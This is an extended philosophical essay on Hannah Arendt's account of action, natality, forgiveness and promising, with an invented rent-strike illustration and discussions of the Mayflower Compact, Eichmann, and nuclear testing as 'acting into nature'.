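# Hannah Arendt on action, natality, forgiveness and promising

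## Action and its uncontrollable consequences, 1929 to 1958

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political philosopher. She studied with Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, fled Germany in 1933, worked for refugee organisations in Paris and reached New York in 1941. *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), her study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, made her reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hannah Arendt* ranks *The Human Condition* (1958) as her most important philosophical work.

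In *The Human Condition* Arendt argued that anyone who acts among other people starts a process that nobody can fully foresee, confine or undo. She saw only two remedies, forgiving and promising. She also warned that modern science had begun to "act into nature" by starting natural processes that would not have occurred without human interference. These claims rest on a distinction between three kinds of activity.

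### Labor, work and action

Labor is the repeated effort that keeps the body alive and leaves nothing lasting behind. Cooking is labor because the meal is eaten and another must be made the next day. Work, which Arendt also calls fabrication, is making durable things to a plan. Together, these things form an artificial world that outlasts its makers. Action is beginning something new among other people by word and deed. It is the only activity that goes on directly between people, without things or materials as intermediaries.

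Arendt ties each activity to a condition of human life. Labor corresponds to biological life, and work to the human need for a lasting world of things. Action corresponds to plurality, the fact that many people, equal yet each unique, share the world. If people were not equal, they could not understand one another or plan for those who come later. If they were all the same, they would not need speech or action, because a few signs could communicate their identical wants. Action would be "an unnecessary luxury" if people were endlessly repeated copies of one model.

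Arendt considers action, unlike labor and work, essential to a human life. A slaveholder lives without laboring, and a parasite uses the world without adding a useful object to it. She calls such lives possibly unjust but certainly human. In her view, a life without speech and action is no longer human, because the person no longer lives among others. Arendt includes speech because a deed without words would have no identifiable doer. Through speech, an actor shows who she is, as opposed to what she is (her talents, her trade, her failings).

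### Natality and its source in Augustine

Arendt connects action to birth through the idea of natality, which holds that each person is born a newcomer and can therefore begin something new. Readers often trace the idea to her doctoral thesis on Augustine's concept of love, which she published in German in 1929. The English version, *Love and Saint Augustine*, does contain the word, along with a sentence from Augustine's *City of God* that Arendt quoted for the rest of her life: "that there be a beginning, man was created".

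Neither was in the 1929 text. Tsao (2010), in *Arendt's Augustine*, shows that Arendt added both in the early 1960s, while revising an English translation that she never finished. Fry, in *Natality*, agrees about the word, and reports that the original thesis uses only "beginning" and "origin". Fry still finds the seeds of natality in the thesis, but Tsao thinks that Arendt changed her mind in the early 1950s. The first edition of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* contains good evidence for his view.

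In that edition Arendt wrote of birth almost as a grievance. Each of us arrives with a body and talents we did not choose, she argued, and people proud of what they have built resent this reminder of what they cannot alter. She hoped for a "consciously-planned beginning of history", which sounds more like fabrication than action. Tsao points out that in 1951 she had not yet separated the two and still described action as the achievement of chosen purposes. Then, in the 1953 essay "Ideology and Terror", she wrote that every new birth guarantees a beginning, though she did not yet use the word "natality". She also quoted Augustine's sentence there for the first time. She made that essay the closing chapter of *Origins* from the German edition of 1955 onward, so later editions contain both views of birth.

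Augustine gives Arendt less support than the quotation suggests. As Tsao notes, the sentence refers only to God's creation of Adam. Arendt surely knew this, since an early footnote in *The Human Condition* records Augustine's view that God created man as a single individual. In section 24, she nevertheless applies the sentence to every newcomer. That claim is her own and needs support that doesn't depend on Augustine.

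### Why birth should ground beginning

In section 24 Arendt writes that people insert themselves into the human world by word and deed, and that this insertion "is like a second birth". The impulse comes from the beginning that entered the world when they were born, and they respond to that beginning by starting something on their own initiative. Necessity does not force them to do this, as it forces them to labor, nor does usefulness prompt it, as it prompts work.

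It is not obvious why being born should give anyone this power. Totschnig (2017), in *Arendt's Notion of Natality*, finds that Arendt's explanation seems circular, because she uses birth to explain the capacity to begin and also uses that capacity to explain why birth counts as a beginning. Arendt says repeatedly that the capacity has its root in natality, but also that the beginning inherent in birth can make itself felt only because the newcomer is capable of acting.

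Two common readings of natality do not resolve this difficulty. Some commentators take natality to mean biological birth, but Arendt denies that birth in her sense occurs in nature. For her, one specimen follows another in nature, whereas a human birth brings a unique person into a lasting world. Others treat natality as a metaphor for the capacity to begin, but then her claim means only that this capacity is rooted in itself.

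Totschnig proposes instead that natality means the arrival of newcomers among people who already have ties to one another. A child's parents must build a relationship with her, which changes their relationships with each other, the grandparents and their friends. A few years later she brings home other children, and their parents come with them. Each arrival loosens some ties and creates others, which keeps human relationships from becoming fixed.

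This gives birth a role in the argument, but it explains why a society never becomes permanently settled better than it explains why a particular adult can start something. On the last page she wrote of *The Life of the Mind*, which she left unfinished in 1975, Arendt herself admitted that the argument was "somehow opaque".

Arendt says that what natality brings about always looks like a miracle, though she means nothing supernatural. Her examples are the origin of life from inorganic matter, the formation of the earth and the evolution of human beings from animals. Each was an "infinite improbability" when seen from the processes that came before it. New things happen against the odds of statistical laws, which for everyday purposes amount to certainty, and so one can expect the unexpected from a being capable of action.

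Arendt's argument that action begins something new depends on the premise that each person is unique, so that each birth brings somebody who was not there before. Improbability alone would not be enough, since any particular deal of a pack of cards is extremely improbable and nobody calls it a beginning. She accepts statistics as a description of what people generally do.

Arendt's examples of action as a "miracle" are mostly revolutions, but Totschnig suggests that the concept also fits smaller acts, such as speaking up against the prevailing opinion at a meeting or stopping to intervene when the police abuse a passer-by.

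### How consequences escape the actor

People always act among existing interests and relationships. In section 25 of *The Human Condition*, Arendt observes that most talk and action concerns some worldly object that lies between people and gives them a shared interest, such as a field, a contract or a road. What people have said and done to one another forms a second layer over this, which she calls the web of relationships. This web is intangible, but she insists it is as real as the things people have in common.

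Every action falls into an existing web of human relationships, with its "innumerable, conflicting wills and intentions", so it almost never achieves its purpose, though it does produce a story. The person who acts begins the story and is its hero, in the sense that it is about her, but she is not its author, because other people's actions also shape it. Arendt thinks that philosophers noticed that history comes from human deeds but that no human being made it, and so they invented a hidden author, such as Providence, the "invisible hand" or the "world spirit".

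She derives the boundlessness of action from the web, by which she means that nobody can confine an action's consequences to the people or purpose the actor had in mind. Other people, unlike a carpenter's wood, have plans of their own. Their reaction to a deed is therefore also a new action, which affects third parties, who react in turn, so the chain never stays between two partners. In Arendt's view, even the smallest act in the narrowest circle is potentially boundless, because a single word can be enough to change how everybody relates to everybody else.

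Arendt values laws, property fences and territorial borders for the protection they offer, but none is fully reliable, because each new generation forces its way into arrangements made before it was born. She concludes that natality makes human institutions frail, regardless of the moral failings of the people who run them. For the same reason, she counts moderation, or keeping within bounds, among the chief political virtues.

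Limits of this kind do not make action any more predictable. An actor still cannot know beforehand how her action will turn out or what it will mean. Arendt remarks in section 26 that if the only problem were that we cannot work out all the logical consequences of an act, an electronic computer could foretell the future.

On Arendt's account, the consequences of an act cannot be derived in advance, even with unlimited time and skill, because they depend on how other people reply. Each reply is itself a beginning that the original act does not contain, and some of those who will reply are not yet born. The act's meaning is also missing at the start. A craftsman can judge the finished product against a model he had in mind beforehand, but an action can be judged only at the end of its story, often when all the participants are dead. The historian therefore understands what happened better than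 the people who did it.

Arendt makes a similar point in "The Concept of History", an essay she collected in *Between Past and Future* (1961). Unpredictability, she writes, "is not lack of foresight", and neither the engineering of human affairs nor training in prudence will remove it. Only "total conditioning", which she equates with "the total abolition of action", might cope with it. She had the concentration camps in mind. In her analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, total domination aimed to turn people into interchangeable bundles of reactions and to eliminate spontaneity. Even terror, she adds in the essay, can enforce predictable behavior only for a time, and its own future is uncertain.

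A determinist would not accept this. He would say that if people's replies have causes, a large enough computer with complete information could predict them. Section 26 doesn't refute this view. Arendt's remark about computers depends on the premise that people can begin things, so someone who rejects the premise has no reason to accept the remark. The remark does show what Arendt thinks better forecasting would leave out. A forecaster could predict the average of many cases very well and still miss the one person who breaks the pattern.

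The last item on the list is irreversibility, which means that nobody can undo what has been done, even when its consequences could not have been known. In section 32, Arendt argues that the processes that action starts endure, whereas the Greeks measured human affairs against eternal nature and found them fragile. She agrees with the Greeks that the deed itself is gone the moment it is over. People have always been able to destroy whatever they made, and by 1958 they could potentially destroy the earth, which they did not make, but they have never been able to undo a process that began with an action, or even to control one reliably. Forgetting who started a process does not stop its consequences.

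She argues that fabrication uses up its strength in the end product, whereas an action's strength can grow as its consequences multiply. A single deed can in principle go on having effects until mankind comes to an end. Nobody can foretell how an action will end because, she writes, "action has no end". People who act therefore always become "guilty" of consequences they never intended or foresaw.

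### An illustration: a table and a rent strike

Suppose that a carpenter makes a table. In the same week, at a meeting in an apartment building, a tenant proposes that everyone withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. (The example is an invented illustration, not one of Arendt's.)

The carpenter's week goes roughly as planned, but the tenant's does not. Half of her neighbours agree, and one of them tells the landlord, who repairs two apartments, offers those families a private deal and takes a third family to court. A man who had never spoken in public turns out to be good at it and takes over the organising, in a direction the first tenant dislikes. Two old friends stop greeting each other on the stairs. Ten years later, a new tenant moves in, finds either a tenants' association or lingering resentment, and starts doing something about it.

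| | The table | The rent strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning | The carpenter has a design before the first cut. | The tenant has a hope, but no model of what will follow. |
| End | The job ends with the finished table. | No moment completes the deed, and its effects run on through other people. |
| Control | The carpenter decides, within the limits of wood and skill. | The tenant chooses her words. The neighbours and the landlord choose their answers. |
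| Undoing | The carpenter can break up a bad table and build another. | The tenant can withdraw the proposal, but everyone has heard it, and withdrawing is a further act with effects of its own. |

Whether she started something brave or something foolish also remains open for years, and she will not be the one who settles it.

The contrast is a little too clean. The carpenter cannot restore the tree, so fabrication is also partly irreversible, although that loss is complete when the table is finished. If the tenants' committee buys the table and meets around it, the carpenter's work may also have consequences he could not foresee. Arendt concedes in "The Concept of History" that nobody can entirely predict the use and later history of a made thing once it enters the human world, so a maker is always an actor as well. Her categories work better for sorting aspects of what people do than for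 sorting people or whole episodes.

### Freedom without sovereignty

People are supposed to be most free when they act, yet they seem least free then, because they are caught in the results of what they themselves began. According to Arendt, much of Western philosophy concluded from this that people should stay out of human affairs, so that they could at least keep mastery over themselves.

She thinks the advice rests on a mistake that nearly everyone has made, equating freedom with sovereignty. She uses "sovereignty" to mean complete mastery of oneself and of what one's acts lead to. If freedom required sovereignty, nobody could be free, because each person lives among others who also act. This limit doesn't come from human weakness. She points out that even a very powerful god is not sovereign in a religion with many gods, since only a being who was entirely alone could be.

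So the tenant was free when she made her proposal, but she was never going to be sovereign over the strike. The landlord, for all his power, is not sovereign either. Arendt thinks that people who pursue sovereignty anyway end up either dominating everyone else or, like the Stoics, retreating into an imaginary world in which other people do not exist.

Arendt argues that it is wrong to conclude that people are not free because they never remain masters of their acts, and equally wrong to conclude that they can be sovereign because they are free. At this point in the book, she offers no alternative to sovereignty and only asks whether the capacity to act contains something that lets people live with not being in control.

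### Chance and process

Some critics doubt that what Arendt describes is freedom. Joshua Miller, in *Forgiveness and the Problem of Irreversibility*, complains that her account makes freedom "indistinguishable from randomness". He says her actors do not know what they are doing until they have done it, and afterwards look at the results like spectators. Some of her own phrases lend some support to this reading. She writes that other people may stimulate an initiative but never condition it, and that action may "proceed from nowhere, so to speak".

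Arendt's text contains a reply based on speech. An actor identifies herself in words, "announcing what he does, has done, and intends to do". Unlike a tossed coin, the tenant can explain why she wants to withhold the rent, and her neighbours can argue with her. She also makes her proposal in a particular setting, a cold building whose landlord ignores letters. Tsao reads Arendtian initiative as this kind of response to a situation that the actor did not choose. A deed can therefore make sense to everyone present even if nobody could have predicted it.

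The reply answers much of Miller's objection, but not all of it. We can use it to tell an action from noise once somebody has performed it, but it doesn't explain how the beginning came about, or what made it the tenant's own doing rather than a lucky impulse for which she then took responsibility. Arendt makes this harder to explain when she adds, in section 32, that people hardly ever reliably know the motives behind a deed.

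Scholars also disagree about how action relates to processes. Arendt distrusted the modern habit of seeing history and society as a single process that carries individuals along, and she saw its most lethal form in totalitarian movements. Kathrin Braun concluded in 2007 that natality offers the opposite, a politics whose time is not the time of processes. Hyvönen (2016), in *Invisible Streams*, objects that action starts processes as well as interrupting them, and that an interruption that started nothing would be inconsequential. Arendt herself wrote that "wherever man acts he starts processes."

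Hyvönen reads the texts correctly. Section 32 is titled "The Process Character of Action", and Arendt's account of irreversibility there would fail if action were a pure break in time. Braun also has some textual support, because Arendt does say that human initiative constantly interrupts historical processes. But the interruption is the first moment of a new chain of events. The strike interrupts the monthly routine of paying rent, and the tenants have to deal with its consequences from that evening on.

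Hyvönen then needs another way to separate the processes Arendt feared from those that action starts. He suggests that the dangerous kind is a single, self-propelled process that absorbs every particular event and works without people's awareness, whereas the processes of action unfold as a series of responses that the actors can see. The claim about what actors can see only partly fits Arendt, who holds that the story is necessarily hidden from actors while they are caught up in it. Unlike someone caught in the dangerous kind of process, the tenant can see each reply as it comes and answer it, but she does not see the story that the replies form together.

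If every beginning also starts a process, then no kind of action is without consequences. Any relief from those consequences would have to come from further acts, which would have unpredictable consequences of their own.

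## Forgiveness and promises as remedies, from 1950 onward

In 1950 Arendt dismissed forgiveness as a pretence. By 1958 she had accepted that only further acts could relieve people of the consequences of acting, and she named forgiving as one such act.

### From reconciliation to forgiveness

In early 1950 Arendt visited Germany for the first time since she had fled. She walked in the Black Forest with Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Bearing Logs on Our Shoulders* (2011) reports that they discussed revenge, forgiveness and reconciliation. Back in New York that June, she opened her *Denktagebuch* ("thought diary") with several pages on these subjects. Borrowing an image from the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, she described a wrong as a load that the wrongdoer carries on his shoulders.

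Arendt thought that nobody could take that load away, although someone who forgives claims to do so. *A trajetória do perdão na obra de Hannah Arendt* (Correia, 2020) quotes passages in which she objects that one party poses as superior while the other asks for something people cannot grant each other. In her view, forgiving destroys equality so thoroughly that no relationship should be possible afterwards. She wrote that in practice, people who say they forgive are renouncing revenge, keeping quiet and walking past. She preferred reconciliation, in which the injured person accepts what has happened and helps to carry the load. That restores equality, because the two become jointly responsible, though not jointly guilty.

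She also objected to what she took to be the Christian basis of forgiveness. *Artifacts of Thinking* (Berkowitz and Storey, 2017), a collection of essays on the notebooks, includes her argument that forgiving assumes "we-are-all-sinners". On that assumption, anyone could have done the same thing, so nobody is in a position to judge it.

Her view changed within three years. In April 1951 she separated Jesus from later Christian doctrine. She now thought he had wanted to replace being guilty with merely having done a wrong, rather than to expose a guilty human nature. In January 1953 she wrote that no action is possible without mutual forgiveness, since people never fully know what they are doing. A month later she added that forgiving continues the action already under way in a direction the action did not contain, without revoking anything.

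Scholars disagree about how much Arendt's view changed. In his chapter of the collection he edited with Storey, Roger Berkowitz argues that forgiveness in *The Human Condition* is largely the old reconciliation under a new name, because Arendt defines it as "mutual release". Correia sees more of a break and suspects that Arendt had moved away from Nietzsche's critique of Christianity, though he admits that he can't trace the steps in her papers. Correia has a good point about the object of the act. In Arendt's 1950 account, the injured person comes to terms mainly with a fact, whereas in her 1958 account, the injured person forgives somebody.

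### How forgiving interrupts a process

In section 33 of *The Human Condition*, Arendt observes that people usually escape the troubles of one activity through another. Work relieves labor by providing tools and a lasting world. Work treats everything as a means to something else, and action and speech remedy this by producing stories that give things meaning. The remedies for action's own troubles come from action itself rather than from a higher faculty, and like all action, they depend on other people.

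Without forgiveness, Arendt writes, our capacity to act would be "confined to one single deed from which we could never recover". She compares a person who is never forgiven to the sorcerer's apprentice, who did not know how to break the spell he had started.

Vengeance is the automatic reaction to a wrong, which makes it easy to expect and even calculate. It keeps the process going by giving the other side something new to avenge. Forgiving is also a reaction, but nobody can predict it from the offence, so Arendt counts it as a new beginning. She thinks it frees both parties.

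Arendt considers punishment an alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite, since both try to end something that could otherwise go on forever. She adds that people "are unable to forgive what they cannot punish", and that they cannot punish what has turned out to be unforgivable. She calls this link structural but says little to defend it. Perhaps she means that both acts settle an account, so if no penalty could settle it, waiving the penalty would not either.

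Arendt credits Jesus with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and she insists that it deserves to be taken seriously in a secular sense. On her reading of the Gospels, people must forgive one another before they can hope for God's forgiveness. She also retranslates a verse from Luke. The Greek verb translated as "forgive" originally meant to dismiss or release, and the one translated as "repent" meant to change one's mind and turn back. In her version, a man who has trespassed returns and says he has changed his mind, and the other person releases him.

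Correia infers that the offender has to ask for forgiveness, and that the injured person has no duty to grant it. The second inference is doubtful, because Arendt writes of Jesus' "insistence on a duty to forgive". Such a duty is compatible with her claim that forgiveness is unpredictable, since people often fail to do their duty.

Arendt applies forgiveness to trespasses, the everyday harm that people do unknowingly because each act creates new relationships. She excludes crime and willed evil, which she considers rare.

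Arendt holds that people forgive what someone did for the sake of who that person is, so she argues that nobody can forgive himself. Other people see who we are more distinctly than we do, and alone we would lack the person for whose sake one forgives.

In the Christian view, only love can forgive, because love is concerned with the person and ignores merits and failings. That would keep forgiveness out of politics, since Arendt thinks love destroys the worldly space that both connects people and separates them. She answers that respect is enough for forgiveness. Respect is regard for a person from a distance and doesn't depend on liking or admiring them.

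### Releasing a person and repairing the damage

Suppose the tenants in the rent strike had promised one another that no household would settle with the landlord alone. A family with a sick baby breaks the promise by accepting a private deal from him, and gets its heating back. The strike weakens, and the household that the landlord took to court loses its case and its savings.

Vengeance would follow a familiar course. The neighbours would stop speaking to the family, somebody would report its unregistered lodger, and the family would retaliate by telling the landlord who organised the strike. Suppose instead that the mother comes to the next meeting and says that the family was wrong to sign and would not do it again. The couple who lost their savings say they will not hold it against her, and the family rejoins the strike.

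Forgiveness has changed how the tenants relate to one another, but it has not restored the lost savings or cured anyone who may have fallen ill in the cold. The other apartments will stay cold until somebody repairs the boiler.

Arendt can obscure this when she writes in section 33 that forgiving serves "to undo the deeds of the past". She is more exact in her 1953 notebook entry, where she writes that forgiving revokes nothing. MacLachlan (2006) argues in *An Ethic of Plurality* that Arendtian release erases neither the deed nor the doer's accountability, because Arendt treats forgiveness as an alternative to punishment, and punishment would be pointless if nobody answered for the past. Forgiveness frees the doer from being nothing more than a wrongdoer. The tenants can therefore forgive the family and still expect it to help with the court costs.

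Release also requires a person who can be released. Derrida, in *To Forgive*, points out that if an earthquake destroyed a community, nobody would think of forgiving it unless they suspected malicious design. Likewise, if frost had burst the pipes, the tenants would have had repairs to make but nobody to forgive.

The broken agreement doesn't quite fit Arendt's categories. The family did not know the other household would lose its savings, but it knew it was breaking its word. That is more than an unknowing trespass and much less than willed evil. Most of the wrongs people ask each other to forgive probably belong in this middle range. Her version of Luke suggests that she meant to include some of them, because a man who says he has changed his mind must have had a choice.

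### Promises as islands

Forgiveness does not help the tenants plan for the rest of the winter. In section 34, Arendt says that promising partly dispels two kinds of uncertainty. One is "the darkness of the human heart," meaning that nobody can guarantee today who she will be tomorrow. The family that signed the private deal is an example. The other is the unpredictability of an act's consequences among equals, as with the landlord's lawsuit.

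Arendt sees promising as the only alternative to mastery over oneself and others. It sets up a few things that everyone can count on, which she calls "islands of predictability", while leaving people as unreliable and events as unpredictable as before. The tenants might now promise that for three months nobody will sign anything before bringing it to a meeting, and that every household will pay into a fund for legal costs.

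She warns that promises lose their binding power and defeat their own purpose when people use them to "cover the whole ground of the future". She does not explain how this happens, but the example of the tenants suggests an answer. If they swore to act together on everything concerning the building for as long as they lived there, some unforeseen event would soon make the oath absurd or unbearable. Somebody would then have to police the others to keep it in force, which would be a return to rule.

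Arendt denies that any single person or nation can be sovereign, but she thinks promising also makes a limited sovereignty possible. People who promise one another to pursue an agreed purpose gain some independence from "the incalculability of the future". They can treat part of the future almost as though it were present, which makes them far more powerful than people who have bound themselves to nothing. They don't need a single will, and the promise is valid only for the agreed purpose. The tenants' sovereignty lasts three months and covers only the signing of private deals.

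Arendt credits Nietzsche with seeing how much depends on the ability to promise, which he called the "memory of the will". She thinks he was wrong to look for the source of power in an isolated individual's will. In Berkowitz and Storey's edited volume, Tracy Strong follows this disagreement through Arendt's notebooks of 1951, where she insists that people can promise only "to each other". Strong connects it with Arendt's search for an American example of politics without any absolute authority behind it.

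### The Mayflower Compact

Arendt found such an example on the *Mayflower*, which reached Cape Cod in November 1620, north of the territory where its passengers had permission to settle. Some of them said that nobody had the power to command them there and that they would do as they liked once ashore. Before landing, 41 men signed an agreement to combine into a "civil Body Politick" and to make laws for it.

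In *On Revolution* (1963), her comparison of the American and French revolutions, Arendt stresses how confident the signers were. They feared the wilderness and one another, yet they trusted in a power that consisted in their mutual promise. No authority had granted them this power, and no means of violence yet supported it.

Arendt uses the Mayflower Compact to distinguish two kinds of agreement that political philosophers often treat as one "social contract". In a mutual contract, equals bind themselves to one another and gain a power that none of them had alone. In a contract with a ruler, each person gives up power to a government in exchange for protection. Arendt thinks the American colonists had long experience of mutual contracts before they had a theory of them, and that this helps explain why their revolution produced a lasting constitution.

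The Mayflower Compact fits Arendt's account less well than her use of it suggests. The signers called themselves loyal subjects of King James and promised "all due submission and obedience" to the laws they would make. No women signed, and the Wampanoag, in whose country the colonists settled, had no part in the agreement. The compact still supports her narrower point that people without an effective local government can create authority by promising.

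### Whether politics can forgive

Political communities make promises through constitutions and treaties, but it is hard to name a comparable institution for forgiveness. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur raised this as an objection to Arendt in *Memory, History, Forgetting* (2000). Correia quotes him as saying that the impossibility of genuine political institutions of forgiveness proves that forgiving and promising are not a symmetrical pair. *Time Beyond time* (2020), a commentary on the epilogue of Ricoeur's book, explains that Ricoeur places guilt far below and the gift of forgiveness far above, with no conceptual middle ground.

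In 1958 Arendt cited the right of heads of state to commute a death sentence as one of the few public traces of forgiveness. In a draft reply to criticism from the poet W. H. Auden, she conceded that he had convinced her to separate forgiveness from judicial pardon, which removes her best institutional example. The blog anotherpanacea (2008) transcribes the draft from her papers.

The best reply is that forgiveness can be political without being an institution. MacLachlan describes it as a stance that people take in public, a renewal of trust that lets former enemies go back to arguing instead of fighting. The tenants' meeting fits that description because what happened there was public and changed the strike. On Arendt's account, a body that issued forgiveness by procedure would not be forgiving, because forgiving can never be predicted. An institution can at most provide an occasion for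 forgiveness, such as a hearing where an offender speaks to the people he harmed.

Ricoeur is still right that forgiveness and promising are unequal remedies. A community can plan to keep its promises and can enforce them in court, but it can only hope that its members will forgive. Correia, who is sympathetic to Arendt, agrees that she never makes clear how forgiveness would appear in political institutions.

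### Eichmann and the unforgivable

In 1961 an Israeli court tried Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Arendt reported on the trial for *The New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. At the end of the book she writes the verdict she thinks the judges should have given. It tells Eichmann that because he carried out a policy of not wanting to share the earth with the Jewish people and others, nobody can be expected to want to share the earth with him, and that this is "the reason, and the only reason, you must hang."

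Arendt does not mention her theory of forgiveness there, as Grace Hunt notes in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Forgiveness* (2013). Hunt links the theory to Eichmann's case through Arendt's description of genocide as an attack on human diversity. Forgiving repairs relationships among people who differ, and Eichmann had helped destroy the plurality that all such relationships depend on.

This moves the limit Arendt drew in 1958, when she excluded willed evil from forgiveness and said that people can neither forgive nor punish "radical evil." The Eichmann she saw in Jerusalem was a thoughtless functionary who spoke in clichés and seemed to have no wicked motives beyond advancing his career, yet his deeds were still unforgivable. In lectures in 1965, she explained that one pardons a person, not a crime, and that this rootless kind of evil leaves no person to pardon.

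Her support for the hanging also seems to conflict with the claim that such crimes are beyond punishment. Berkowitz (2011), in *The Power of Non-Reconciliation*, reads the verdict as a refusal of reconciliation, which would remove the conflict. The hanging would then be a declaration that the world has no place for the man who did this, rather than a penalty in proportion to the crime, since no such penalty exists. This reading fits her words and brings back reconciliation, the term she had preferred in 1950. It also makes the verdict more a political decision than a legal one, which gives a defender of ordinary criminal law reason to be uneasy.

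Derrida quotes Arendt's sentence linking forgiving to punishing and rejects the link, along with the assumption that forgiveness must stay on a human scale. He also doubts that the offender has to ask for forgiveness. He argues that forgiveness "must and can forgive only the un-forgivable", so excusing a venial or excusable act does not count as forgiving it. This argument exposes a weakness in Arendt's account, because a person who could not have known what her act would cause seems to need an excuse rather than forgiveness.

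Haddad (2007), in *Arendt, Derrida, and the Inheritance of Forgiveness*, gives the best answer. Derrida inherits a religious tradition in which forgiveness is both an unconditional gift and something that depends on repentance, and he holds that the word loses its meaning without the unconditional side. Arendt does not adopt that side, and Haddad sees no reason why she must. He also corrects Derrida's suggestion that human forgiveness must be a sovereign "I can", because Arendt holds that no action, including forgiving, is sovereign. But he concedes that the forgiveness she describes may be too fragile to save politics in the way she wants.

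The example of the tenants provides a further answer. The family that broke its promise had no full excuse but had done nothing unforgivable, and the neighbours' decision to release it still deserves to be called forgiveness. Derrida's worry about sovereignty is harder to dismiss. A person who says "I forgive you" can be claiming a position above the other, and Arendt herself had objected to this in 1950. *The Human Condition* does not return to the objection.

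Derrida also remarks that only the victim may forgive, never a third party on the victim's behalf. This gives a reason, independent of Arendt's, to think no court or nation could have forgiven Eichmann, since the people with the standing to do so were dead.

### Promises among criminals

At the end of section 34, Arendt writes that political morality, apart from custom, has nothing to support it except people's good will to forgive and be forgiven, and to make promises and keep them. She holds that these precepts arise from "the will to live together with others in the mode of acting and speaking", not from a higher authority.

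Members of a criminal gang may keep their promises to one another for years and forgive one another's mistakes, and be more dangerous for it. Arendt could disqualify the oath of the SS, whose members swore obedience to Hitler, because she distinguishes submission to a ruler from a promise among equals. But that distinction does not exclude promises within a gang of equals, and by her own account those promises give the gang power.

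MacLachlan makes a related point about forgiveness, calling it "a mitigating factor at best" if Arendt means it as the remedy for the immoral potential of action. Forgiveness does not apply to deliberate crime, so it cannot protect political life from people who set out to destroy it. MacLachlan looks for the missing standard in what Arendt called *amor mundi*, love of the world. By this standard, the principles behind an act are good if they sustain a public world in which different people can speak and act freely, and bad if they damage it.

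The same standard, which has some basis in section 34, rules out the gang's pact. If the two precepts come from a will to live together with others, then people who promise one another to rob or kill their neighbours have abandoned that will towards them. Arendt condemns Eichmann on nearly the same ground, for presuming to decide who he would share the earth with.

The reply succeeds only with an added premise, because promising and forgiving regulate conduct among people who already count one another as partners. Neither faculty determines who those people are. The signers of the Mayflower Compact, for example, could have kept every word of it and still have had to justify their conduct to the Wampanoag, who were not party to it.

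## Acting into nature, from nuclear physics to genetics and climate

Forgiveness and promising both depend on other people, so in section 33 of *The Human Condition* Arendt calls it "very dangerous" to use the capacity to act anywhere except in human affairs. She thinks modern scientists and engineers have begun to do this. Besides observing nature, taking material from it and imitating it, they now act into it by starting processes of their own. She writes that this seems to have carried irreversibility and human unpredictability into nature, where there is no remedy for them.

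### Where the idea comes from

Arendt set out the idea of acting into nature in 1958, in both *The Human Condition* and a journal article, *The Modern Concept of History*. The article became the first part of "The Concept of History" in 1961. It already contains nearly all of the later passage on the idea, including the claim that the nuclear discoveries were the turning point. For the 1961 version, Arendt reworded some sentences and added a note about ancient and medieval towns, whose walls cut them off sharply from the surrounding country. She does not mention forgiving or promising in either version of the passage. The claim that nature offers no remedy comes from *The Human Condition*.

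In the article she approaches the idea through the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), who held that people can fully know only what they have made. He thought God made nature and people make history, so people should study history. Arendt thinks his acceptance that people can't fully know nature is out of date, because they can now start natural processes much as they start historical ones. In the 1961 version she adds that a modern Vico would have turned to technology.

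*The Human Condition* traces acting into nature to a different origin. Since Plato, political philosophers had disliked the uncertainty of action and tried to treat politics as a craft, with a plan and an expert to carry it out. Arendt argues that they never got rid of action but helped redirect it towards nature. This began harmlessly with the scientific experiment, in which investigators stopped waiting for natural events to occur and set up conditions that provoked them. She gives little evidence that treating politics as a craft caused this turn towards nature, but her argument about remedies does not depend on that link.

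### Stages of technology

In section 20 of *The Human Condition*, Arendt divides modern technology into stages. The steam engine belongs to the first, in which people imitated natural processes and used natural forces for their own purposes. She sees no difference in principle between using steam and the older use of wind and water. The new element was the coal that fueled the engines. Early machine tools likewise copied the movements of the human hand with more power.

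In the next stage, that of electricity, people channeled natural forces into the human world, which earlier builders had tried to shield from the elements. Manufacturing, once a series of separate steps, became the continuous process of the assembly line. Arendt counts automation as the latest stage of this development. In automated production, she argues, separating the operation from the product makes as little sense as asking whether nature made the seed for the tree or the tree for the seed.

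Arendt wrote that nuclear technology would go further, by bringing to the earth forces otherwise found only in the universe around it. She used the future tense because in 1958 she saw such forces at work mainly in bombs and laboratories.

Arendt's two accounts disagree about when acting into nature began. In *The Human Condition*, people already start processes that would never have happened without them in the electrical stage. In "The Concept of History", she says they reached this point only with the nuclear discoveries. Section 32 of *The Human Condition* suggests a way to reconcile the two. There she describes people becoming more skilled at releasing processes that would otherwise have lain dormant, until they could start processes of which the earth's own nature seems incapable. On this reading, electrical engineers were already releasing dormant processes, and the ability to start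 processes beyond the earth's own nature came with nuclear physics.

### Splitting the atom

Arendt's main example is nuclear fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, which splits into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If at least one of these, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. In a bomb, fissions multiply for about a millionth of a second before the material blows itself apart. The physicist sets up the conditions and the reaction then continues on its own, whereas a table takes shape only while the carpenter works on it.

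An experiment normally takes place in a closed space, so any failure stays there. In a footnote, Arendt cites the philosopher Günther Anders, her first husband, who argued in 1956 that the word "experiment" no longer fits nuclear bomb tests, because the effects are so large that "their laboratory becomes co-extensive with the globe".

An American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 shows what he meant. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add very little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced.

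Arendt's other illustration is a remark by Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany and then worked for the US Army. He told the *New York Times* in December 1957 that basic research "is when I am doing what I don't know what I ...". Arendt takes this as a serious description of acting into nature. It is weaker evidence than she thinks, because not knowing the result is dangerous only when the research itself starts a process in nature. An astronomer who points a telescope at an unfamiliar part of the sky doesn't know what she will find either, but looking at the stars doesn't change them.

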